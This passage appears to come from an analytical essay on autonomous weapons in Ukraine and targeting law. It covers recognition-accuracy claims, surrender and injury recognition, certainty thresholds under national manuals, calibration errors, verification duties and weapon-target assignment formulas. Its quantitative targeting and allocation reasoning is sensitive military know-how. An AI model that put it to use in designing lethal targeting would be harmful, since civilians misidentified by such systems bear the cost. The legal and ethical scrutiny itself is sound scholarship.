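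This is a large improvement, but the evidence comes from interviews, not a controlled comparison, and units with the software may also have had better crews or easier targets. More importantly, a hit rate measures whether the drone reaches the object somebody chose, so a strike on a civilian lorry counts as a hit if the lorry was the chosen target.

CSIS also reports that software which once recognised targets at 300 metres now does so at an average of one kilometre in combat, and at up to two kilometres in the best conditions. Developers intend it to spot decoys and camouflage that fool human eyes, but the article gives no error rate for this or for recognising ordinary vehicles at any distance.

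The Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, ran a more systematic test with seven companies in 2026. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* gives the ministry's account. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

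A shared scenario with a stated pass mark is better evidence than a company's own demonstration, but three attempts are very few. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, and one that hits 80 per cent of the time would pass about nine times in ten. The account mentions no civilian vehicles, decoys or changes of weather. With only the intended vehicle to find, the drones had little opportunity to choose wrongly, so the result is almost no evidence about false alarms.

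A test of false alarms would have to be much larger. If a system sees n different harmless vehicles and reports none of them as targets, its true false alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, by a standard statistical rule. To show a rate of one in 2,100 or better, testers would need to show the system more than 6,000 different lorries, in conditions like those of the mission, without a single false alarm. They could use recorded images for much of this, if the images came from places and seasons the software had not trained on.

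The ministry also says that hits by AI-guided drones have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but without the number of launches, this may only mean that the army used more of them. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same test, repeats the ministry's assurance that a human decides when to use force. Brave1's test covered seven companies and one scenario, while the report counts more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make drones with AI, and 46 AI products on the state's marketplace for weapons technology, including modules that recognise targets.

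Some drones may already choose their own targets. CSIS found no weapon in Ukraine that independently finds, selects and attacks targets. A few weeks after The Decoder's article, however, Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reported analysts' comments to the BBC on the Hornet, a Ukrainian attack drone. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence information company, said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them to military targets as they find them. If his description is right, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. He also said the system was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment.

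The recent attacks were on supply vehicles and the roads that link Russia with occupied southern Ukraine. Supply vehicles are harder to recognise than tanks because they may be ordinary lorries. Wood (2026) writes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that both armies have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount rapid assaults. Software trained on footage of such vehicles in military service could learn to treat a common type of van as a target. Brown's figure for training footage and the analysts' claims of greater accuracy do not show how often a Hornet picks the wrong vehicle.

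One expert in UNN's survey also worries about navigation. A drone flying 200 kilometres on its own might accumulate navigation errors and start searching in the wrong place, where it could threaten friendly forces or civilians. The formula's count of harmless objects would then be wrong too, because the staff estimated it for a different area.

### Legal facts that a camera cannot see

Better recognition would reduce confusion between launchers and lorries, because they differ physically. Some legal distinctions have no reliable physical sign, because they depend on what a person intends or how someone is using an object at that moment.

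A soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is protected from attack, but there is no single agreed way to do it. The ICRC notes that Belgium, Cameroon and France, among others, understand a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A sensor that measures the position of limbs may confuse a soldier who lowers a rifle before raising his hands with one who is about to shoulder a rifle.

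Injury is also hard to recognise with limited sensors. The law protects soldiers whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, but a wounded soldier who goes on fighting remains a lawful target. A soldier who cannot fight may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help, while an unhurt soldier may lie still to take cover. A lawful target can become protected in seconds, and the system's last image may have been taken before the change.

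Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He may be attacked during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy, but he remains protected if he means to sell them for himself. A camera would record the same theft either way. Wood lists other forms of participation that are hard to see, such as acting as a lookout or directing mortar fire by mobile phone. On video, a lookout using a phone on a roof looks like anyone else making a call there.

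A building can become a military objective, or stop being one, without changing appearance. A hotel can be a military objective while troops sleep there and stop being one after they leave. A British manual that Sari cites gives the example of an enemy headquarters, which ceases to be a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. Because a building's status in these cases depends on what happens in or around it, a target profile based on walls and windows could not distinguish a military objective from a civilian building, however accurately the system applied it.

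In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) warned the Geneva expert group of the risk autonomous weapons pose to wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers, and recommended a ban on those that target people directly. In an earlier paper, it wrote that a large swarm unable to recognise such soldiers could leave no survivors, which might amount to denying quarter, which one of the oldest rules of war forbids.

Wood thinks that critics make surrender look harder to recognise than the law does. A surrendering soldier has to express the intention clearly, so observers don't have to guess it. Recognised signals include dropping weapons and raising hands for soldiers, rocking the wings for aircraft, and lowering the flag for ships. Wood says that machines can recognise such patterns reliably and that some existing platforms already do. That claim needs as much scrutiny as a claim about recognising launchers, because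 success with clear gestures in good light would not show how often a system misses a half-raised arm in smoke.

Wood argues that the duty to spare the wounded depends on the information reasonably available. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear a wounded man, and must spare him. The pilot of a fast aircraft often cannot, and in that case the law does not require him to. For people without uniforms, Wood would have a cautious system treat everyone as a civilian until it detects an unmistakable act, such as firing at troops. This rule relies on acts that a camera can often detect, rather than on a person's role, which it cannot. It would miss a lookout with a telephone, but it would protect a man calling his wife.

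The comparison with the pilot has a weakness, because a commander cannot give a pilot better eyes but can often choose a different weapon. If an armed force sends a drone with a poor camera when one with a better camera is available, the poor camera does not excuse the result, because the duty of precautions covers the choice of weapon. Wood accepts that a system's limits restrict where commanders may use it.

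### Whether the weapon or its use must distinguish

Wood mainly argues against the broader claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell lawful targets from protected people and objects. Human Rights Watch has written that such weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in doing so reliably. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, requires the machine itself to be able to distinguish appropriate targets from inappropriate ones before anyone may use it.

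Wood replies that the duty of distinction falls on people and concerns their attacks. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and no one considers it unlawful for that reason. The person who uses it must know what it does and direct it accordingly. Some weapons that search for tanks might also hit farm or construction machinery. A commander may use them in an empty desert, and perhaps even near a few excavators if destroying the tanks is vital and no more discriminating weapon is available. Using them beside a busy building site would probably be unlawful. Whether an attack with such a weapon is lawful therefore depends on the circumstances and cannot be judged from the weapon alone.

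Wood gives the example of an invented attack on an enemy command centre where five to ten civilians work. He assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would not be excessive. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises soldiers by their uniforms would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful and also required, since the attacker must choose the means that does less harm to civilians.

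Wood argues that choosing the drone can hardly be worse than choosing the bomb, despite the objection that the drone singles out civilians while the bomb kills them incidentally. The drone cannot violate the rule, because it is not an agent and only carries out a process that the commander started. Any violation must therefore lie in the commander's choice. The commander directed both weapons at a command centre, which is a military objective, and expected the drone to kill fewer civilians.

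This shows that a weapon need not distinguish perfectly before anyone may use it. But the example favours the drone, because somebody has already verified the building, every civilian the drone kills would have died in the bombing, and the only alternative is worse. In the launcher mission, nobody has verified any vehicle, most of the lorries are nowhere near a launcher, and a lorry that the system hits would otherwise have been safe. Such a strike is hard to describe as incidental harm from an attack on something else.

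The ICRC also treats each occasion on which a system selects and attacks something as a separate attack, which must be lawful on its own and directed at a military objective. Wood looks at the whole deployment, so on his view a commander can weigh a few mistaken strikes against the value of the launchers. The two positions are closer in practice than this suggests, because the ICRC does not call every autonomous weapon unlawful and Wood does not approve of every use.

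If the weapon looks at each vehicle once, the commander should expect it to hit more than two lorries for every launcher. Wood's questions about a system's known failings would rule out that mission, at least if a Reaper crew could look at each vehicle instead. If the weapon takes two independent looks, it would mistake a lorry for a launcher both times in about one mission in three, and would find eight launchers in an average mission. Wood could defend that if the launchers were important and no better weapon was available, but the ICRC sets no number of expected strikes on civilian vehicles below which it would stop calling the attack indiscriminate.

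## How certain a system must be before it attacks

The mandate for the launcher mission sets a certainty threshold of 95 per cent, but no treaty sets a numerical threshold. Additional Protocol I has two rules on doubt. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. If they doubt whether an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not. Neither rule specifies how much doubt triggers it.

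The diplomats who drafted the protocol in the 1970s argued about how certain an attacker must be, but did not settle the question. They rejected a Belgian and British proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019), lawyers who taught at the US Naval War College, conclude that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt, because armed forces have always attacked despite some doubt. They find general agreement only that speculation is not enough to justify an attack.

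### What states require

National military manuals fill the gap with different standards. Sari collects the main ones, and the last column of the table shows how each would apply to a vehicle that is 60 per cent likely to be a launcher.

| Source | Standard | Probable result at 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | More likely than not | Attack permitted |
| United Kingdom | No attack in cases of "substantial doubt" | Unclear, since a 40 per cent chance of error is arguably substantial |
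| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | No attack |
| United States | Honest belief in good faith, not "mere speculation" | Depends on the evidence behind the belief |
| ICRC Commentary of 1987 | Even "slight doubt" calls for more information | No attack yet |

Only the Norwegian standard translates directly into a number. A vehicle that the system has reported after one look, with a 31 per cent chance of being a launcher, does not meet even that standard. Many lawyers reject the ICRC Commentary's standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

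Under the British manual, the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation, so the amount of doubt that counts as substantial depends partly on military pressure. The American manual rejects the presumption of civilian status but still does not allow an attack on a man merely because he is of military age.

Governments sometimes set a higher standard as policy. In 2013 the United States announced that counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields would require "near certainty" about the target and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be killed or injured. Its forces in Afghanistan and Iraq had to be reasonably certain that a target was legitimate, a standard called positive identification. Schmitt and Schauss caution against inferring a legal threshold from such orders.

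A soldier can act on "reasonable certainty" without turning it into a number, but software has to compare a score with a threshold. Someone therefore has to decide whether reasonable certainty means 80 per cent or 95, and the manuals give little help. Sari considers it lawful for software to apply the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt by holding fire below a set level of certainty, provided that a reasonable commander would accept that level.

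### A threshold that moves with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss argue against looking for one fixed threshold of certainty. They say it does not match how armed forces choose targets and fails to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns, as the rules on attacks should. ICRC guidance from 2009 supports part of their case by making the standard of doubt depend on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. Schmitt and Schauss express their approach in formulae, but they warn against using these as mechanical calculations and decline to say when a commander is certain enough.

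The American lawyer Geoffrey Corn proposes specific levels of certainty for different kinds of target. He borrows them from US law on police searches, which requires stronger evidence for more intrusive steps. Corn would accept reasonable suspicion for an attack on military equipment in a conventional battle. He would require probable cause for objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of evidence (more likely than not) for civilians said to be taking part in the fighting. For unconventional targets far from active fighting, he suggests something like clear and convincing proof.

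Corn's scale is hard to apply in the launcher mission because the level of certainty required depends on what the vehicle is, which the system has yet to identify. Reasonable suspicion would be enough for a launcher, but the higher standard for civilian objects applies to a lorry. Choosing the lower level would assume that the vehicle is a launcher before the evidence has shown it. A cautious designer would therefore use the standard for civilian objects whenever the two look alike.

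Adjusting the threshold to the stakes also requires someone to know the stakes at the time. A commander watching a video feed may see that a launcher is about to fire, or that the supposed launcher has children beside it. A weapon out of contact has only the threshold people gave it, or a rule for adjusting that threshold. A rule that lowers the threshold for a launcher with a raised rack also lowers it for a tipper lorry with its bed up, if the weapon mistakes the lorry for a launcher.

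### How the costs of error set a threshold

A simple calculation makes the idea of a moving threshold precise. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher rather than leaving it alone, and H the harm of hitting a lorry. If holding fire counts as zero, the expected value of an attack is

p × B − (1 − p) × H.

This is positive when p × (B + H) is greater than H, so the system should attack only if

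p > H / (H + B).

If hitting a lorry is 19 times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 per cent. Conversely, a commander who sets the threshold at 80 per cent is acting as if one wrongly destroyed lorry cancelled out the benefit of four destroyed launchers, and one who sets it at 50 per cent is acting as if it cancelled out the benefit of only one.

Attacking all 29 vehicles that the system reports after one look would bring a benefit of 9B and a harm of 20H, which equals 380B. The attacks would be worthwhile only if the harm of hitting a lorry were less than half the benefit of destroying a launcher. Attacking only the vehicles confirmed by a second, independent look just passes the threshold, with a benefit of 8.1B and a harm of 7.6B. The mission would destroy about eight launchers, but its net benefit would equal that of destroying only half a launcher.

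The threshold has to apply to each vehicle, since an average can meet it even when one attack should not go ahead. Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent, and the system is 97 per cent sure of 19 vehicles and 57 per cent sure of a twentieth. The average is 95 per cent, but the twentieth vehicle is 38 points below the threshold.

Even if a system always meets its threshold, it can make many mistakes over a long campaign. Fifty missions with four attacks each make 200 attacks. If each attack has a 95 per cent chance of hitting a launcher, about 10 will hit a lorry instead. If the errors are independent, a single mission has about a 19 per cent chance of hitting at least one lorry, and the chance that all 200 attacks hit launchers is less than one in 25,000. Each mission's commander can truthfully say that every attack was very likely to hit a launcher, but whoever approved the threshold for all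 fifty missions could foresee about ten destroyed lorries and should have to justify that number as well as the 95 per cent.

### Why doubt may not be a matter of costs and benefits

When the benefit of an attack is very large, the formula lets the system attack a vehicle that is probably civilian. Suppose a launcher is about to fire on a crowded market, and destroying it would do four times as much good as hitting a lorry would do harm. The threshold falls to 20 per cent, so the system may attack a vehicle that is four times as likely to be a lorry as a launcher. Hardly any lawyer would accept this. The ban on attacking civilian objects has no exception for attacks with a large expected benefit, and proportionality balancing applies only to lawful targets.

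Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, gives a philosophical version of this objection. He criticises what he calls the "Balancing Approach", under which the required certainty and the risk that soldiers must accept to avoid mistakes vary with military and humanitarian considerations. In a seminar under the same title, Haque and Al-Hakim (2012) discussed two moral differences that the approach leaves out. Killing someone is generally worse than letting someone die, and killing civilians intentionally is worse than killing them unintentionally. A commander whose system destroys a lorry has killed the driver, but one whose system spares a launcher that then kills someone in the market has failed to prevent a death that the enemy caused.

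A defender of the formula can reply that H should be larger. If wrongly killing a person counts ten times as much as failing to save one, the threshold rises. This accounts for the difference between killing and letting die, but a large enough benefit still pushes the threshold below one half.

Haque instead sets a minimum level of certainty that no benefit can lower. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his view, the attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be reliable enough to justify a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty varies. Reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader if waiting for better information is not feasible, while attacking a member with only minor clerical duties might require near certainty. His theory and the formula therefore differ most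 when the stakes are very high and the evidence is weak.

Haque's condition about reliable evidence also addresses cases where a high probability rests on no information about the target itself. Suppose that 96 of every 100 vehicles on a certain track at night are launchers. Any vehicle there is 96 per cent likely to be one, even if the system's camera has failed and it has no data on that particular vehicle. The formula would permit the attack, but on a natural reading of Haque's condition, the commander would have no adequate basis for a belief about the vehicle. Sari cites a judgment that supports the same conclusion, in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The appeals judges did not accept that attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place, and required a case-by-case distinction between civilian and military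 targets.

The ICRC objects to numbers more generally, arguing that the legal status of people and objects depends on context and values that no formula can fully capture. This argument is most convincing for a civilian who may or may not be taking part in the fighting. It is weaker for telling a launcher from a lorry, because the two are physically different and most of the doubt is about what the camera has seen.

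The formula is still useful despite these objections, because a commander can accept Haque's minimum and use the formula to find out when it is too low. If hitting a lorry is 19 times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, a 70 per cent threshold is reckless even for someone who weighs only harms against benefits. The objections only give further reasons for caution.

### When another look is worth the delay

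A system that is not certain enough to attack can often look again, but it has to weigh the benefit of better evidence against the chance that the target will escape.

A second look is useful only if it could change the decision. In the launcher mission it could, because an independent second look that agrees with the first raises the probability from 31 per cent to 95, and one that disagrees lowers it to about 4. A blurred image that could raise the probability only to 50 per cent would not by itself justify a delay, because the system would hold fire whatever it showed.

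The next table extends the example to four looks. It assumes that the looks are independent, that the system attacks only vehicles reported on every look, and that the limit of four attacks does not apply. The last two columns give the benefit minus the harm, measured in launchers destroyed.

| Looks that must agree | Launchers hit | Lorries hit | Net value if H = 19B | Net value if H = B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
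| 1 | 9 | 20 | −371 | −11 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.008 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.0002 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Two looks pass the 95 per cent threshold, but a third is much better because it gives up less than one launcher and removes nearly all the remaining risk to lorries. Even if nine in ten of the reported vehicles drove away before the third look, attacking the rest would be worth 0.7 of a launcher, slightly more than attacking everything after the second look. The launchers lost by taking a fourth look would outweigh the further reduction in risk to lorries. If hitting a lorry were only as bad as destroying a launcher is good, the system should stop after two looks.

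If the system's looks at a launcher are not independent, a third look may delay the attack without making it much safer. Waiting also reduces the benefit of attacking if the launcher is about to fire, because destroying it afterwards may prevent the next salvo but not the one already launched.

The duty to verify a target is closer to a calculation than the rule on doubt is, because it requires whatever is feasible, and feasibility expressly depends on both military and humanitarian considerations. New Zealand's manual, for example, tells commanders to consider the reconnaissance available, how complete and reliable their information already is, and the risk to their forces in gathering more. Reaching the threshold therefore does not end the duty. If the system is 96 per cent sure and another look from a different angle has no drawback, the attacker should take it.

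A person may also provide the extra look. Sari thinks that if people can feasibly check a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires them to do so, other things being equal, unless the delay would remove almost all the military advantage. He offers no figure for how much delay is too much, so a commander who wants a fast system has an incentive to judge human checks infeasible.

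### When the system's confidence is wrong

The threshold protects lorries only if the system's stated confidence is accurate. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 95 in 100 of the vehicles it rates as 95 per cent likely to be launchers are launchers. Recognition software often gives an image only a score, which engineers have to convert into a probability by testing.

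A system can be badly calibrated even if it recognises vehicles as well as its makers claim. Suppose engineers convert its scores into confidence levels using equal numbers of launchers and lorries, and 98 per cent of its reports are right with that mix. In the square, the system would assign 98 per cent confidence to each report after one look, but the correct figure is 31 per cent. It would attack all 29 vehicles it reported and record each attack as having passed the 95 per cent threshold.

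Engineers can correct the figure if they know how many lorries there are for each launcher, but that ratio may change during the mission. If a convoy doubled the number of lorries in the square to 2,000, two looks would give 91 per cent certainty instead of 95. A system still using the old ratio would keep attacking when the true certainty was below its threshold.

Law professor Charles Trumbull's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) warns that a weapon trained on synthetic data may perform differently in a new environment. The ICRC notes that enemies try to deceive such systems, which makes the systems less reliable in war than in peacetime. A method that correctly converts a system's scores into probabilities on a test range may therefore be wrong at the front, and nobody may notice until after the attacks.

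Trumbull also shows how a high average accuracy can hide one dangerous kind of mistake. His hypothetical weapon identifies armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with ten of each, about one attack in eleven would hit a bus. He would have commanders use the weapon at night, when children are unlikely to be on board, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses are usually parked. Using it at night makes a mistake less harmful but no less likely, while keeping it away from schools means it encounters fewer buses.

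Trumbull goes too far in concluding that, with these measures, the operator can be confident that the weapon will not strike civilian objects. An empty bus is still a civilian object, and a test that revealed a problem with buses may have missed one with fire engines. The commander can also plan around a weakness only if he knows about it. In the launcher mission, a system could be right about 95 per cent of all the vehicles it rates at that level and still be nearly always wrong about lorries carrying pipes.

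Testing calibration takes many examples. If a system gives each of 100 vehicles a 95 per cent chance of being a launcher, and 95 of them are launchers, its true reliability could be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. If hitting the wrong vehicle does 19 times as much harm as hitting a launcher does good, then at 89 per cent each attack does more expected harm than good. In wartime the evidence is usually worse, because staff may never see the wreckage of a vehicle the weapon destroyed behind enemy lines.

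### What the attacker has to verify

A confidence figure usually indicates only whether an object matches a profile. Sari's account of verification goes further and has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, confirming the individual object and characterising it legally. The treaty expressly mentions only the legal characterisation. He derives the other three from the treaty's wording, its drafting history and state practice.

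Attackers need information about the particular target, and a 1973 ICRC commentary treated having no information about a military objective as a bar to attack. When a tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges found no credible intelligence that there were military targets where the shells fell. A bare claim that enemy troops might have been inside the walls did not help him. An autonomous weapon gathers much of this information itself, so if a sensor fails, the weapon may not have enough information to justify an attack.

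The attacker must also judge how good the information is. A manual on air and missile warfare, written by a group of experts, calls for sources that are reliable and recent enough, and warns attackers to allow for enemy disinformation. For a person launching an autonomous weapon, this means asking whether the system could detect a decoy or mud on its lens. It also means asking whether the system's confidence is well calibrated, since that confidence is a claim about how reliable the evidence is.

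Before the weapon is launched, lawyers can do much of the work of assessing whether launchers are lawful targets, but only as a class. Confirming the individual object matters most when time passes between recognition and attack. Norway's manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. Suppose a system is 95 per cent sure that a vehicle is a launcher, but the vehicle then passes behind a barn. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the system then follows a different vehicle, the probability of hitting a launcher falls to about 86 per cent. The match score may still be 95 per cent, because it was calculated for the vehicle that went behind the barn.

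The duty to verify targets requires attackers to make feasible checks, but not to be right every time. At the conference that drafted the protocol, Britain objected to wording under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified targets correctly, because it implied an absolute obligation. So if ten of 200 attacks on launchers hit lorries instead, that does not prove ten breaches. Staff who skipped a feasible check may have breached the duty even if every weapon hit a launcher.

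### Whether people can finish verifying before launch

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when attackers must determine whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate this determination to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, people must make the determination by the time they activate it. The ICRC therefore treats each attack as beginning at activation, and points out that a treaty on mines already applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

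Sari holds that the duty to verify a target continues until the system has identified the particular object. At activation there is only a category of target and an area, with no specific vehicle to verify, so the system must perform the final confirmation. Other duties that depend on knowing the target, such as weighing harm to civilians, also remain to be fulfilled.

He adds that the ICRC cannot easily separate technical tasks, which it allows machines to perform, from legal ones. A system that matches a vehicle to a profile with a set level of confidence is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, and the legal duty includes both. He also finds a tension in the ICRC's paper, which says that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions by themselves and that attackers should keep collecting information during an attack where feasible. If the attack begins when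 the system is activated, the machine may be the only one able to collect that information.

Sari argues that the ICRC must either allow machines to perform some legal assessments or conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. The treaty's wording strongly supports his argument, because it refers to "the objectives to be attacked" and does not expressly require a person to carry out every step.

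However, the dilemma does not cover every case, as Sari suggests it does. The ICRC asks users to make sure that whatever triggers a strike will be a military objective. If enemy submarines are the only objects in a stretch of sea that fit the weapon's target profile, a commander could reasonably give that assurance without knowing which submarine the weapon will strike. Sari would say that the commander has verified a category and not an object. But if nothing else in the area can trigger the weapon, it is hard to see how verifying the individual submarine would protect civilians any further.

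In the launcher mission, the ICRC's approach allows staff to launch only if they are satisfied beforehand that no lorry can be expected to trigger a strike. Under Sari's, they may launch if the system can perform the remaining checks well enough, but they must also plan for what happens later, for example by having the system return control to a person or disengage when a convoy arrives. A machine has no legal duties, and if jamming cuts the link, people can do nothing more after launch. Their compliance then depends on how well they tested the system and which checks they built into it, so both approaches require considerable work before launch.

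Sari would allow people to delegate all four parts of verification if the system can verify targets "above the threshold of doubt" and the military benefit of using it outweighs the likely harm to civilians. States have not agreed on that threshold. Even if they all adopted his view of timing, a Norwegian commander could set the system to attack at 51 per cent certainty, while a French one would probably have to set it much higher.

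## Ranking the targets that remain

Suppose the system in the launcher mission has looked at the vehicles several times, and seven pass its 95 per cent threshold, but it may attack only four. If all seven are launchers, the rule of distinction permits an attack on any of them, so it doesn't help the system choose. The mandate's only instruction on priority is that launchers preparing to fire come before parked ones, so the system needs some way to order the rest.

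### Who decides what a target is worth

Military planners distinguish high-value targets, which the enemy needs for its own plan to work, from high-payoff targets, whose loss would do most for the attacker's plan. Suppose a single command vehicle calculates firing data for all ten launchers. Its value is high because the enemy can hardly do without it, but destroying it would gain the attacker little if the attacker's troops are about to withdraw beyond the range of the rockets. An analyst can judge value to the enemy from intelligence, but payoff depends on what the attacking commander means to do next, so army staffs commonly write a separate list of high-payoff targets for each phase of an operation.

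A time-sensitive target needs an immediate response because it is about to do harm or will soon be out of reach. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* puts such targets in a category that needs special consideration. It also warns planners not to assume that they must improvise against every mobile target, since an air plan can cover most of them in advance. Mobility alone therefore does not make a target such as a launcher urgent.

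In NATO doctrine, intelligence staff rank the parts of the enemy's forces by how much each contributes to enemy operations, and subordinate commands nominate targets. Once the joint commander has approved the prioritised list, each subordinate command receives its own extract, which may include targets that other commands nominated. A launcher shelling one infantry brigade may be the land commander's most urgent problem but rank low on the joint list. NATO lets the land commander treat it as a "component critical target", one step below the joint commander's time-sensitive targets. The United States would prefer staff at the air operations centre to draft the list before the joint commander approves it, which would give airmen more influence over the first version.

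NATO accepts that attacking a time-sensitive target may mean taking more risk. If a commander accepted a higher risk of misidentifying such targets, the errors would be concentrated at the top of the list. Suppose the system needs only one look before attacking a vehicle that seems ready to fire, but needs a second to confirm a parked one. After one look, it identifies five vehicles as launchers ready to fire, but only two are launchers with raised racks, and the other three are tipper lorries with raised beds. These five come first, so at least two of its four attacks would be on lorries, even though about 95 per cent of the parked vehicles on its list are launchers.

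### Allocating weapons that may miss

A ranked list does not say how many weapons each target should get. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In the textbook version, every target has a value V, and each weapon sent against it has a probability p of destroying it. If n weapons attack the target and succeed or fail independently, it survives with probability (1 − p)^n. The planner chooses the allocation that makes the total value expected to survive,

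V₁ × (1 − p₁)^n₁ + V₂ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ + …,

as small as possible with the weapons available. This is the same as making the expected value destroyed as large as possible.

Suppose there are two weapons and two targets. Each weapon has a 0.5 chance of destroying target A, which is worth 10, and a 0.8 chance of destroying target B, which is worth 6.

| Allocation | Expected value destroyed | Same, if A is only 60% likely to be a real target |
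|---|---|---|
| One weapon on each | 5 + 4.8 = 9.8 | 3 + 4.8 = 7.8 |
| Both on A | 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Both on B | 6 × 0.96 = 5.76 | 5.76 |

If A is certainly real, the best plan is to send one weapon to each target, even though A is more valuable. A second weapon sent to A would add only 2.5, because half the time the first has already destroyed it, while the same weapon adds 4.8 at B. When all the weapons are alike, a planner can find the best allocation by sending each one in turn to wherever it adds most. When they differ, this method can miss the best allocation, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty different weapons can be assigned to 20 targets in about 10^26 ways. Planners therefore use search methods that discard whole groups of poor combinations, or fast approximations that come close to the best answer.

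If the attacker can see the result of the first shot before taking the second, it should fire at A first, then at B if A is destroyed or at A again if A survives. This raises the expected value to 9.9. The gain is small in this case, and it requires a weapon or observer that can tell whether the first shot worked.

The formula requires a value for each target, but a commander's list usually gives only their order. Ranking A before B is consistent with values of 10 and 6, or of 10 and 3. In the second case, both weapons should go to A, because that destroys an average value of 7.5, compared with 7.4 for one weapon on each target. Somebody has to turn the ranking into values. If an engineer does it months earlier, that choice could decide whether any weapon attacks B, and the commander might never learn of it.

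### Legality as a filter or as part of the score

In the last column of the table, A may not be a lawful target. The formula multiplies A's value by 0.6 to account for this, and the best plan is still to use one weapon on each target, which destroys an expected value of 7.8. A rule that excludes doubtful targets before the ranking begins leaves only B, and using both weapons on it destroys an expected value of 5.76. The rule lowers the expected value destroyed by 2.04, about a fifth of the value of A.

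That overstates the loss from excluding A, because the 7.8 for sending one weapon to each target counts an attack on a civilian vehicle as only a wasted weapon. There is a 40 per cent chance that A is a lorry. If a weapon is as likely to destroy a lorry as a launcher, the expected harm of sending one to A is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, times the harm of destroying a lorry. Once the harm of destroying a lorry exceeds 10.2, slightly more than the value of A, excluding A scores higher even by the formula. If destroying a lorry is 19 times as bad as destroying A is good, which is the ratio behind the 95 per cent threshold, the plan with one weapon on each target scores 7.8 − 38, or about −30.

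A score that includes this harm would therefore reject A too. The two methods give different results when the possible benefit is extremely large. In the case of the launcher about to fire on a crowded market, weighing harms against benefits permitted an attack on a vehicle that was probably a lorry, whereas a filter would still exclude it. If a designer treats legality as one factor among others and deducts a fixed number of points for doubt, the system can select a sufficiently important target even when attacking it would be unlawful.

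Another weakness of a score is that some candidate always ranks first. If the seven best matches in the square are all lorries, one of them still has the highest score, whereas a filter can return an empty list.

Doctrine and law both put legal screening first. According to Sari, legal criteria apply throughout the targeting cycle, but staff rank only validated targets, and they assess proportionality before a target reaches the prioritised list. The ICRC likewise explains that an attacker must first satisfy distinction and proportionality, then also take all feasible precautions to reduce the remaining harm.

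Filters lose information, however. A vehicle at 94.9 per cent drops out and one at 95.1 per cent stays. Among those that stay, a system that ranks only by value would put a launcher worth 10 at 95 per cent certainty ahead of one worth 9.8 at 99.9 per cent. The first target is worth 0.2 more, but it has a 5 per cent chance of being a lorry, 50 times the risk of the second. A sensible design therefore also uses the probability to rank the targets that pass the filter. Multiplying value by certainty gives 9.5 for the first and 9.79 for the second, which reverses the order even without counting the harm to the lorry's driver.

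A filter also needs a category that software can apply. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter on military uses of AI, starts from a tension between the open-ended wording of targeting law and AI's need for clear parameters. One example is NATO's treatment of dual-use facilities, which serve both soldiers and civilians. NATO's text says that such a facility may or may not be a military objective. Germany objected that it always is one, because its military use is what makes it dual-use. The United States replied, in effect, that calling an object dual-use doesn't resolve the question, since it either is a military objective or it isn't. A programmer could not write one filter for a railway station that satisfied all three. The allies would agree on how to classify a truck-mounted launcher, and the only doubt would be whether a particular vehicle was one.

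### When two targets offer a similar advantage

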